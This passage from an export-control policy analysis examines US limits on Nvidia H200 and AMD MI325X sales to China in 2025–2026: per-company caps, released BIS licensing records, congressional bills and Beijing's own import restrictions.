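|---|---|
| A small order | About 1,700, with no licence and no effect on the country's quota |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signed a security agreement | 100,000 |
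| One company with approved "National Verified End User" status | 320,000 over two years |

The rule measured these allowances in total processing performance (TPP). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the basic country quota as 790 million TPP, which is 50,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each. Nvidia and AMD chips would have counted towards the same quota in proportion to their speed. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards.

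The rule did not solve the problem of a total that grows with the number of buyers. An approved company's allowance was separate from the country's, so a country with three such companies could have received more than a million chips:

3 × 320,000 + 50,000 = 1,010,000

Small orders created another gap because they did not count toward the national quota. Thirty buyers taking 1,700 chips each would have received 51,000, more than the country's entire basic quota.

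Quotas also give some companies an advantage over others. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the AI diffusion rule favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and smaller cloud companies. The 75,000-chip cap would have nearly the opposite effect in China. It wouldn't restrict a small company that can afford only 10,000 H200s, but Alibaba would have to give up most of the order it wanted.

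*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) described the AI diffusion rule as possibly "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before most companies had to start complying. It is therefore a useful example of how to write quotas, but nobody found out whether BIS could enforce them.

### No sales, a national ceiling or slower chips

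The main alternatives differ in how many H200s they would allow one company and the whole country to buy:

| Policy | Limit for one company | Limit for China |
|---|---|---|
| No sales | 0 | 0 |
| National ceiling alone | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Per-company cap alone | 75,000 | 75,000 for each buyer |
| Cap and ceiling together | 75,000 | About 1 million |
| Performance limit at the H20's level | No H200s, but any number of H20s | No H200s, but any number of H20s |

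Banning H200 sales to China would address both the total number of chips sold and how many go to any one company, and BIS would not have to monitor licensed buyers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 that would ban the sales. But a ban would do nothing about smuggled chips, the United States would lose its 25% share of the sales, and officials feared that Huawei would benefit.

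A national ceiling alone is the simplest quantity limit to administer, because BIS needs only the exporters' totals. Chinese companies can't change those totals by buying through subsidiaries or renting chips to each other inside China. The national ceiling is also the limit that matters to anyone worried mainly about how many models China can run. But without a per-company limit, the richest buyer could take most of the chips and train models on a scale that such a limit would prevent.

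A performance limit is easier to enforce after the sale because the buyer cannot make the chips faster, though it can get more of them. A company would need about 500,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 75,000 H200s, and that many would be expensive to buy, power and connect. It would need only about 90,000 to match their memory bandwidth. A limit on TPP therefore restricts training models much more than using them to answer users, unless it also covers memory.

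The per-company cap looks most useful alongside a national ceiling, as officials reportedly intended. The cap would slow the largest training runs, and the ceiling would limit everything else.

### Would sales hold back Huawei?

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology and denies Huawei the revenue it needs to improve its chips. The more developers use Nvidia's CUDA software, the more tools and programmers it attracts. Huawei would have fewer customers to fund its research and find faults in its software. The administration made part of the same case. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

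Demand from Chinese companies supports the argument. Alibaba and ByteDance were keen to order H200s even though Huawei's chips were available, which suggests that they thought Nvidia's were better or easier to use. Beijing's restrictions also support it to some extent, because the government would have had less reason to discourage Nvidia's sales if they posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers.

However, Huawei loses revenue only if it would otherwise have sold more chips, and a memory shortage, rather than weak demand, appears to limit its output. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 adds to China's computing power without displacing a Huawei chip. H200 sales might still weaken Huawei's hold on developers or force it to lower its prices, but those effects are harder to measure.

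Beijing can also use Nvidia's sales to help Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed* describes a proposal to limit a company's Nvidia purchases based on its purchases of Chinese accelerators. A company that wanted more H200s would then have to buy more from Huawei or another Chinese designer. If Beijing kept the H200 out altogether, developers would have no American technology to depend on. On the day BIS published its rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip.

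Recent history doesn't settle the question. Huawei's output grew while Nvidia's Chinese market share fell to almost nothing, as Nvidia's argument would predict. But American restrictions, Beijing's pressure on buyers and heavy investment in Chinese chips all happened at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The H200 sales were also too small to test Nvidia's argument. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

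The per-company cap is hard to reconcile with this argument. A company that wanted 200,000 H200s but could buy only 75,000 would need nearly 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to make up the difference, and its engineers would have to learn Huawei's software. A supporter of the cap could reply that Beijing wants its largest companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and that 75,000 H200s are enough to keep each company's researchers working with CUDA. The company might then train its models on Nvidia chips and serve customers with Huawei's, which would give the United States only part of the dependence it hoped for.

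### The wider dispute over the sales

Most critics in Congress objected to the sales themselves, not to how BIS divided them among companies. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had defended the January rule's conditions but said he had advised Trump against selling H200s to China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Trump had "negotiated away our export controls", and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law. The White House replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

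Their disagreement is partly about whether anyone can separate civilian buyers from the military. Nvidia has said that China's military has not bought its chips. IAPS considers the separation "unfeasible" because of Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion. If IAPS is right, a per-company cap could be counterproductive in one respect, because spreading the same national total across more companies would give the military more potential suppliers, though each would have fewer chips.

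In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that export controls had strengthened America's lead. They said China was getting around the controls through smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A limit on licensed purchases addresses none of these directly, and it could make smuggled or rented chips more attractive to a company that has used up its allowance.

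Chinese companies have mostly expressed their view through their orders. The Chinese government opposes tighter controls in general, even though it has discouraged purchases. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, urged the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". The government's two positions are compatible if Beijing wants to decide for itself when Chinese companies depend on foreign chips.

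### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to give Congress a say in chip exports like the one it has in arms sales. The draft covered every processor at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before allowing sales to hostile countries, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond.

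Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, that version would require a licence for chips above one performance threshold and bar chips above a second, higher threshold from going to countries of concern. Meeks said the higher threshold would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. He would have preferred to ban the H200 too, but the committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment that would only have stated that H200 sales to China endangered national security.

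Sacks opposed the bill because he thought it would limit Trump's freedom to negotiate. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted "present", said "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that a review at the end of the process would delay chip production.

The Senate version, by Republican Jim Banks, shortened the Blackwell ban to 18 months. Before approving a licence for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break the rules on users or give unauthorised parties remote access, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill would make the department answerable for these promises, most of which the exporter makes to the department under the January rule.

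It would also rule out blanket approvals. If lawmakers saw each licence before it took effect, they could notice that one Chinese company was buying from both Nvidia and AMD. Blocking the sale would be harder, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave their approved destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, said the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

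The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. One option is a location check by "ping", in which a server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The department could instead choose regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The Senate version, by Republican Tom Cotton, would also make exporters report chips that someone had diverted or tampered with.

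Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House text calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back beforehand. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, led a campaign against the bill, arguing that it would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted".

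Location checks would help BIS find H200s that had left China or Blackwells that had entered it. They would be much less useful for enforcing a per-company cap, because the location of a chip in Alibaba's data centre doesn't show whether Alibaba or one of its customers is using it. An inventory could confirm that the chips were still there, but BIS would need the cloud company's customer records to find out who was using them.

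### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Senators added both bills to their version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed and that they could release the text within days.

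Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, though it has passed one every year for more than 50 years. The main provisions of the two chip bills do not limit how many chips one company may buy. If the bills became law, BIS could still raise or drop the 75,000-chip limit, but Congress would have 30 days to object to the resulting licences.

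## March to May 2026: what the export licences allowed

On 14 May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The limit for each was 75,000 chips, and a company could order them from Nvidia itself or from a distributor, such as Lenovo or Foxconn, according to Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026).

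In March officials were still discussing the limit of 75,000 chips per company. By May it was part of the licensing terms, according to a Reuters report summarised in Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. Lenovo confirmed that it was one of the companies approved to sell H200s in China under Nvidia's licence.

The news came while Trump was in Beijing for talks with Xi (Catenaa, *US clears 10 Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200 chips*), but large deliveries did not follow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry (The Decoder, *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun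 shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

### How the licensing records became public

On 22 December 2025, before BIS finished its rule, two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Kessler to ask for the records. They cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information when the chairman or senior minority member of the appropriate committee requests it. This includes applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind each decision, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). They set a deadline of 12 January and asked Kessler to brief their committees before he approved any H200 licence.

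The act allows a committee to publish the records it receives only when secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 19 November 2026 to publish, Inquisitr reported, and its chairman, Brian Mast, released the documents that afternoon. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

The main document is a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, three days before the Reuters report. It covers applications from December 2025 onwards, but not the sales BIS approved after 11 May. By July, licences were reaching a broader group of buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

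### Who could buy, and how many

By 11 May BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs, out of 3,444,160 that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals covered 21 applications. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) identifies nine of them:

| Buyer | Exporter | Chips approved |
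|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance, through Beijing Bytedance Technology | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| ByteDance, through Beijing Zitiao Network Technology | AMD | 75,000 |
| Tencent, through Tencent Technology | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Tencent, through Oriental Power Holdings | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | AMD | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a short-video company | AMD | 75,000 |
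| Baidu, a search and AI company | Nvidia | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | Nvidia | 4,000 |
| Twelve other approvals | Nvidia | 307,868 |
| Total | | 879,868 |

EconoTimes' wording leaves some doubt about whether Kuaishou's chips were AMD's, but the totals indicate that they were. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that puts Nvidia's share at almost 580,000 chips. That leaves about 300,000 for AMD, which matches four licences of 75,000.

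The twelve remaining approvals average about 25,700 chips each. JD.com is presumably one of the buyers they cover, since Reuters named it in May. Nvidia had 17 approvals, but Reuters put the number of companies at about ten, so some approvals probably covered distributors or several units of the same group.

The documents describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped". An export licence permits a sale but doesn't require anyone to complete it, and few of these chips had reached their buyers by the summer.

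### Why the requests were so large

The 3.4 million chips requested probably overstate what Chinese companies meant to buy in 2026. At $28,900 each, the price implied by earlier estimates of the government's fee, they would have cost about $100 billion:

3,444,160 × $28,900 ≈ $99.5 billion

Lokmat Times noted that Jensen Huang had estimated China's whole AI market could be worth $50 billion that year. The requests also exceeded the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for 2026.

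Some of the requests may have been duplicates, because a company that could buy from Nvidia or through several distributors might appear in an application for each route but use only one. Exporters may also have requested several years' supply at once, because licences normally last four years. Alibaba's requests totalled about 950,000 chips, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Alibaba had earlier been preparing to order more than 200,000, and either explanation could account for much of the difference.

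BIS approved 25.5% of the chips requested. If the requests included duplicates or later years' purchases, it approved a larger share of what the companies wanted for 2026.

### The evidence for a limit of 75,000

At least seven of the 21 approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips, and none was for more. Buyers that asked for much more than 75,000 got 75,000. Alibaba, for example, had asked for 950,000 and received 8% of that. Buyers that asked for less than 75,000 got the full amount. ServerNews reports that BIS approved the full requests for Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000).

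Tencent's case is less clear. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, more than half of the national ceiling estimated by the Center for a New American Security. BIS approved 75,000, yet ServerNews also lists Tencent among the companies whose requests BIS met in full. Nvidia may have replaced the December application with a smaller one after learning how many chips BIS would allow. A tally of the final applications would then show no cut, even though Tencent had originally wanted nearly six times as many H200s.

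The approvals, together with the Bloomberg and Reuters reports, make it very likely that BIS was applying a limit of 75,000 chips per company. Alibaba, which runs a huge cloud business, and DiDi, which runs a ride-hailing app, were approved for the same number, which would be surprising if BIS had set each quantity based on the buyer's needs and the risk of military use.

The terms of that limit are much harder to work out, because BIS has not published it as a rule. A list of approvals from one five-month period cannot show whether the allowance was annual or permanent, or who chose the number in every case. For example, AMD might have asked for 75,000 chips for Kuaishou because it had read Bloomberg's report and expected BIS to refuse a larger request.

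### Two licences for ByteDance and Tencent

The licences for ByteDance and Tencent allowed each group to buy 75,000 H200s from Nvidia and 75,000 MI325Xs from AMD. Hawkins and King had reported in March that AMD's chips would count towards the same 75,000-chip limit. The licences therefore allowed twice as many chips as the reported limit, and about 2.3 times as much total processing performance (TPP).

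Between March and May, officials may have dropped the plan to count Nvidia's and AMD's chips together. Bloomberg had reported only that the plan was under discussion. BIS could then have limited each exporter's sales to a buyer separately, which would have been easier to administer because Nvidia and AMD hold separate licences.

BIS may instead have given each legal entity its own allowance. Both AMD licences name a different subsidiary from the one on the same group's Nvidia licence, which fits this explanation, but large groups often buy equipment through several subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons. Two Nvidia licences of 75,000 chips each for different subsidiaries of one group would be stronger evidence. The nine approvals that EconoTimes identifies include no such pair.

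If the limit applied to each exporter separately, a corporate group could buy at most 150,000 chips, because only Nvidia and AMD had licences to sell them. If BIS counted each legal entity separately, a group would have no fixed maximum.

An oversight is the least likely explanation. EconoTimes describes both AMD buyers as wholly owned subsidiaries, so BIS would have had little trouble tracing their ownership. BIS already checks a buyer's ultimate parent when a Chinese company wants chips for a site abroad, and the same check would have linked each group's two licences.

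Alibaba did worse than its rivals. It requested more chips than any other company whose total request is known, but the committee's total for it is only 75,000, which leaves no room for an AMD licence on top of Nvidia's. If BIS did limit each exporter separately, Alibaba could probably have doubled its allowance by also requesting MI325Xs. It may have preferred not to, because its engineers would have had to support AMD's software as well as Nvidia's.

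Baidu's 43,000 chips bring the total for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to 418,000, nearly half of all the chips BIS approved. If AMD's chips had counted towards the same limit, these four companies could have bought 268,000.

### The Financial Times figure of 100,000

The Financial Times reported a conflicting figure of 100,000 in August, and The Next Web noted that nobody had documented a change from 75,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also described the allowance as "understood to be up to 100,000 units apiece". The article covered the same deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, so its figure may well have come from the Financial Times.

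| Chips per company | Origin of the figure | Fit with the approvals up to 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | Bloomberg in March and Reuters in May | Matches the largest licences, but not the combined totals for ByteDance and Tencent |
| 100,000 | The Financial Times in August | Higher than any licence and lower than the two combined totals |
| 150,000 | Adding the Nvidia and AMD licences for one group | Matches ByteDance and Tencent only |

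The Financial Times could still be right about August, because BIS might have raised the limit after 11 May. Li's report of wider access in July is weak evidence of an increase, since it concerns the number of buyers, not the size of each allowance. For the period the documents cover, 75,000 chips per licence is much better supported.

### AMD's 300,000 chips and the national ceiling

BIS approved about 300,000 of AMD's MI325Xs, even though outside estimates had implied that the January rule's 50% limit would allow fewer than 40,000.

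To export that many under the rule, AMD would need to have shipped at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers, more than seven times what those estimates imply. Nvidia's approvals are easier to explain because they would require about 1.16 million American shipments of the H200, fewer than the 1.7 million the Center for a New American Security had assumed.

The estimates of AMD's American sales may have been much too low. BIS may also have applied the 50% limit to each licence separately. The rule can be read that way, but this would explain only part of the difference.

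Another possibility is that BIS approved more chips than it expected AMD to deliver. It could have granted several licences and relied on AMD to stop exporting once AMD reached its limit. The approvals would then overstate how many chips China could have received. AMD's shipment figures would settle this, but they are not public.

The total of 879,868 chips is close to outside analysts' estimates of the national ceiling, but largely by coincidence. The analysts assumed that nearly all the chips would be Nvidia's. BIS approved about 270,000 fewer H200s than the Center for a New American Security had calculated and far more of AMD's MI325Xs.

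Converted by TPP, the approvals come to about 976,000 H200 equivalents:

579,868 + (300,000 × 1.32) ≈ 976,000

That is just under the upper limit of one million that officials had reportedly set. But Bloomberg described that limit as a number of chips, and there is no evidence that officials converted AMD's chips before comparing the total with it.

### Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list

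Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies when the committee published the records.

The dates make the picture more complicated. ServerNews gives the history of each listing:

| Company | Chips approved | Position on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Listed since January 2025 |
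| Alibaba | 75,000 | Added in February 2026, when the Pentagon withdrew the new list; listed again in June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | The same |
| BYD | 4,000 | The same |

Only Tencent was on the list in force when BIS approved the sales. Its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total, and the other three companies' 122,000 were 14%. According to Inquisitr, Bloomberg Law also reported that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

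BIS therefore has a sound formal answer to the criticism over Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but it is less convincing about what the government knew. The Pentagon, which is one of the departments that review export licences, had already posted the three names in February. Nvidia disclosed only one small H200 licence in February and spoke of licences for "many customers" in March, so BIS probably approved most of the chips after the Pentagon had shown its view of these companies.

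Tencent had been on the list for almost a year when Nvidia applied to sell it 445,000 H200s, so BIS cannot use the dates to defend its approvals for the company. It can say that the January rule excludes military users, not every company on the list. A company with alleged military ties could still buy chips for a video service or an online shop. But BIS then has to rely on the buyer's assurances about how it will use the chips, even though another part of the government has publicly questioned the company's independence from the military.

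The Commerce Department said its approach was based on the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The department did not explain in that statement why Tencent met those requirements.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that listed companies had received more than 30% of the AI chips sent to China. He said it "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". His percentage is right for approvals under the November list, but the share was 17% under the list in force in May. The records do not show how many chips any of these companies received.

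The focus on companies on the Pentagon's list also drew attention away from other large approvals. ByteDance, DiDi and Kuaishou could buy 300,000 chips between them, more than the four companies on the list, but the committee's summary of the main approvals did not highlight them. A policy that excluded every company on the list would still have let ByteDance buy its 150,000 chips.

### How BIS handled the applications

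On the day the committee released the records, The Next Web covered an investigation into how BIS had approved the sales. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler had pressed staff "in recent months" to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases he had told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

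BIS can lawfully issue a licence that another department opposes, provided that department has had the chance to appeal. The allegation against Kessler is therefore more serious if he told staff to issue licences before a department could appeal, because that would have bypassed the main check on his own bureau. If the departments lost the argument or chose not to appeal, the process followed the regulations, however hard he pushed for the licences.

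According to Inquisitr, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies" and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The spokesperson's statement is compatible with The Information's account, because BIS can consult a department and then overrule it.

Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo rejected the idea that approval had been easy, saying the review and licensing process "spanned more than half a year". The approvals in the released documents came sooner, since only five months passed between Trump's announcement on 8 December and the BIS summary on 11 May. Rizzo must have been counting later licences or work that began before the announcement.

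The few known dates do not suggest that the early approvals were unusually quick. Huang said on 17 March that Nvidia had licences for many customers. That was 88 days after Nvidia applied to supply Tencent, close to the normal 90-day maximum for a review. But some reviews could have been considerably shorter, because Nvidia may have filed some applications much later than December, and BIS published the conditions for approval only in January.

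The Information's sources may also have been describing a different period. The phrase "in recent months", in an article from November, could refer mainly to licences that BIS approved after the summary of 11 May. The pressure the sources described would then be little evidence of how BIS arrived at the figure of 879,868.

The applications' risk assessments are a more direct reason for doubt. The committee said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (chips ending up with someone other than the approved buyer) as "low" in every application. Some of Nvidia's applications named intermediaries that Mast later described as suspected smuggling fronts. Officials can't use the rating to decide which applications need closer study, because it is the same for BYD's 4,000 chips as for Tencent's 445,000. This would matter less if BIS assessed each buyer itself, but its internal reasoning is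 not public.

Meeks said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon drew the opposite conclusion from the totals, telling CNBC that BIS had apparently approved "about one out of every four" and was not granting everything "willy nilly". He also said the number approved was "not that many".

Rasgon compared the approved sales with the size of the chip market, but they are large relative to China's existing computing power. The approved chips are equivalent to 976,000 H200s and would add about 35% to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can already use.

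The approval rate is also weak evidence of careful review, because a limit on quantity would produce a low rate by itself. BIS approved 2,564,292 fewer chips than the exporters requested. Alibaba accounts for 875,000 of these. Nvidia's December application for Tencent accounts for at least another 370,000, if it is included in the total:

(950,000 − 75,000) + (445,000 − 75,000) = 1,245,000

Nearly half of the gap could therefore come from cutting two companies' requests to 75,000 H200s each. An official could do that without examining how either company planned to use the chips. The rest may include outright refusals, duplicate requests and applications that were still pending on 11 May. A count of refused buyers, with the reasons for each refusal, would be much better evidence of how closely BIS examined buyers' applications.

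## January to October 2026: China's own limits and the chips that arrived

A US export licence lets Nvidia send H200s to China, but the Chinese government decides whether they can enter. Most information about its decisions comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times and The Information. The rest comes from American officials and Nvidia, who both had an interest in how the public explained the lack of sales.

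### A halt at customs, then an approval

In mid-January, just as the United States opened the way for H200 sales, Chinese customs authorities told agents that the chips could not enter the country. Beijing partly reversed this about two weeks later, while Jensen Huang was visiting China. It allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and other companies joined a queue for later rounds, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), a Reuters report of 28 January. Three people told Reuters about the approval, two of whom gave details.

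Nobody outside the government seemed to know how it chose the companies. The Next Web describes the January approval as conditional. One condition may have been that the companies also buy Chinese chips, a requirement officials had discussed.

This is the largest quantity of H200s that Beijing is known to have approved. It averaged more than 133,000 per company, far above the 75,000 that US licences later allowed. Under those licences, the three companies could have bought little more than half of it from Nvidia:

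3 × 75,000 = 225,000

But the approval led to no sales that winter. The first US licence that Nvidia disclosed came in February and covered small amounts, so for some weeks the companies probably could not have used Beijing's permission. Nvidia wrote in its annual report late that month that it did not know whether China would let any of the chips in, so Beijing had probably not given firm permission for 400,000. Perhaps the conditions were still under negotiation, or the companies were allowed to order chips but had no assurance that customs would release them.

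### No imports in the spring

By May, American licensing was no longer the obstacle, as about ten Chinese companies had US approval but none had received a chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was protecting its own chip industry. That explanation suited him because it blamed China rather than the licence conditions Nvidia had complained about.

But Nvidia gave a similar account that month. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and could not be sure that Beijing would allow any imports, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In June Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, which The Next Web considers consistent with Lutnick's explanation.

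There is no report that Beijing formally cancelled the January approval, and it may not have needed to. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The commission could stop imports by leaving applications unanswered.

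### The July plan

On 8 July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some H200s. To get approval, a company had to state how many chips it needed and why. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) noted that it also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Feng's own source confirmed that the government planned to let selected companies buy limited numbers. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not confirm the plan, and its spokesperson said only that China had been consistent in its position on US chip exports and favoured cooperation.

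The permission was for training models. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

A sale therefore needed approval from both governments. The exporter applied in Washington and had to show that the chips would not go to the military or delay American orders, while the buyer applied in Beijing and had to show that it needed foreign chips. If one government approved 75,000 chips for a company and the other approved 10,000, the company could import only 10,000.

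Officials were still deciding on a national total in July, but The Information reported that it might be less than 200,000 chips. Only two companies could have bought their full 75,000 within that total. If the ten or so companies with US approval had shared it equally, each would have received fewer than 20,000.

For training alone, however, 200,000 H200s would have been a large addition, more than ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese developers combined use for that purpose. The plan was still modest compared with what their American competitors were building. The Straits Times pointed out that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwells.

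### Why Beijing allowed some chips but not many

Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of computing power without taking customers from its own chipmakers. It had also cited fears that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk. Analysts who spoke to Feng called the July plan a "middle-ground solution" that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese companies developed better chips. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

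Dividing training from inference makes sense for both aims. Chinese companies increasingly run their models on domestic chips, but most still train them on Nvidia's, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). Weak software or slow links between chips can hold up a whole training run, but they matter less in inference because small groups of chips can handle it separately. ChinaTalk's figures imply that training uses only a small part of China's computing power. If Beijing confined Nvidia to training, most of the market would still be open to Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

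Beijing would have some trouble enforcing that division, because a company could switch an H200 from one job to the other overnight. But the Chinese government is better placed than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to detect a switch, because it can inspect data centres on its own territory. A company that hopes for a second batch also has reason to follow the terms of the first.

Events in 2026 also help to show whether Beijing rejected the H20 in 2025 to bargain for better chips or to protect Huawei. The H200 was much better, yet Beijing kept nearly all of them out for months after Washington had approved them. That fits protection better than bargaining, although Beijing could also have been holding out for Blackwells. The July plan suggests that officials were willing to loosen the restrictions when Chinese developers could not get enough computing power.

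### The first deliveries

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had begun. He described them as a "very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), but gave no number in public. His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and "H200s and equivalents", which would include AMD's MI325X. It is good evidence that almost nothing had shipped under either company's licences, because exporters must report to BIS and the committee already had a confidential list of the applications.

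Larger shipments followed within weeks. The Financial Times reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s and that a few other Chinese companies might soon get similar quantities, according to The Standard (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but in November one of its own sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in the previous few months.

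Ten thousand chips are 13% of the 75,000 that each company could buy from Nvidia under the US licence. They are still useful for training, and would need under twelve days to supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for a full allowance, they would provide about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is a sixteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4, so they would help a company more with experiments and mid-sized models than with a model meant to match the American leaders.

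In mid-August Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could resume ordering products containing H200s, but each order still needed the NDRC's approval. By early November Beijing had not approved large-volume imports, although three people told Reuters that small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### The Hong Kong condition

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the US-licensed chips outside mainland China. Regulators told the companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, and use them there.

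Hong Kong was an obvious choice because it already handles more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May, according to The Next Web. Engineers on the mainland can also use computers there over network links. The US ban on using H200s outside China does not seem to have ruled out Hong Kong, since Kessler counted it with the mainland when he described shipments under the licences.

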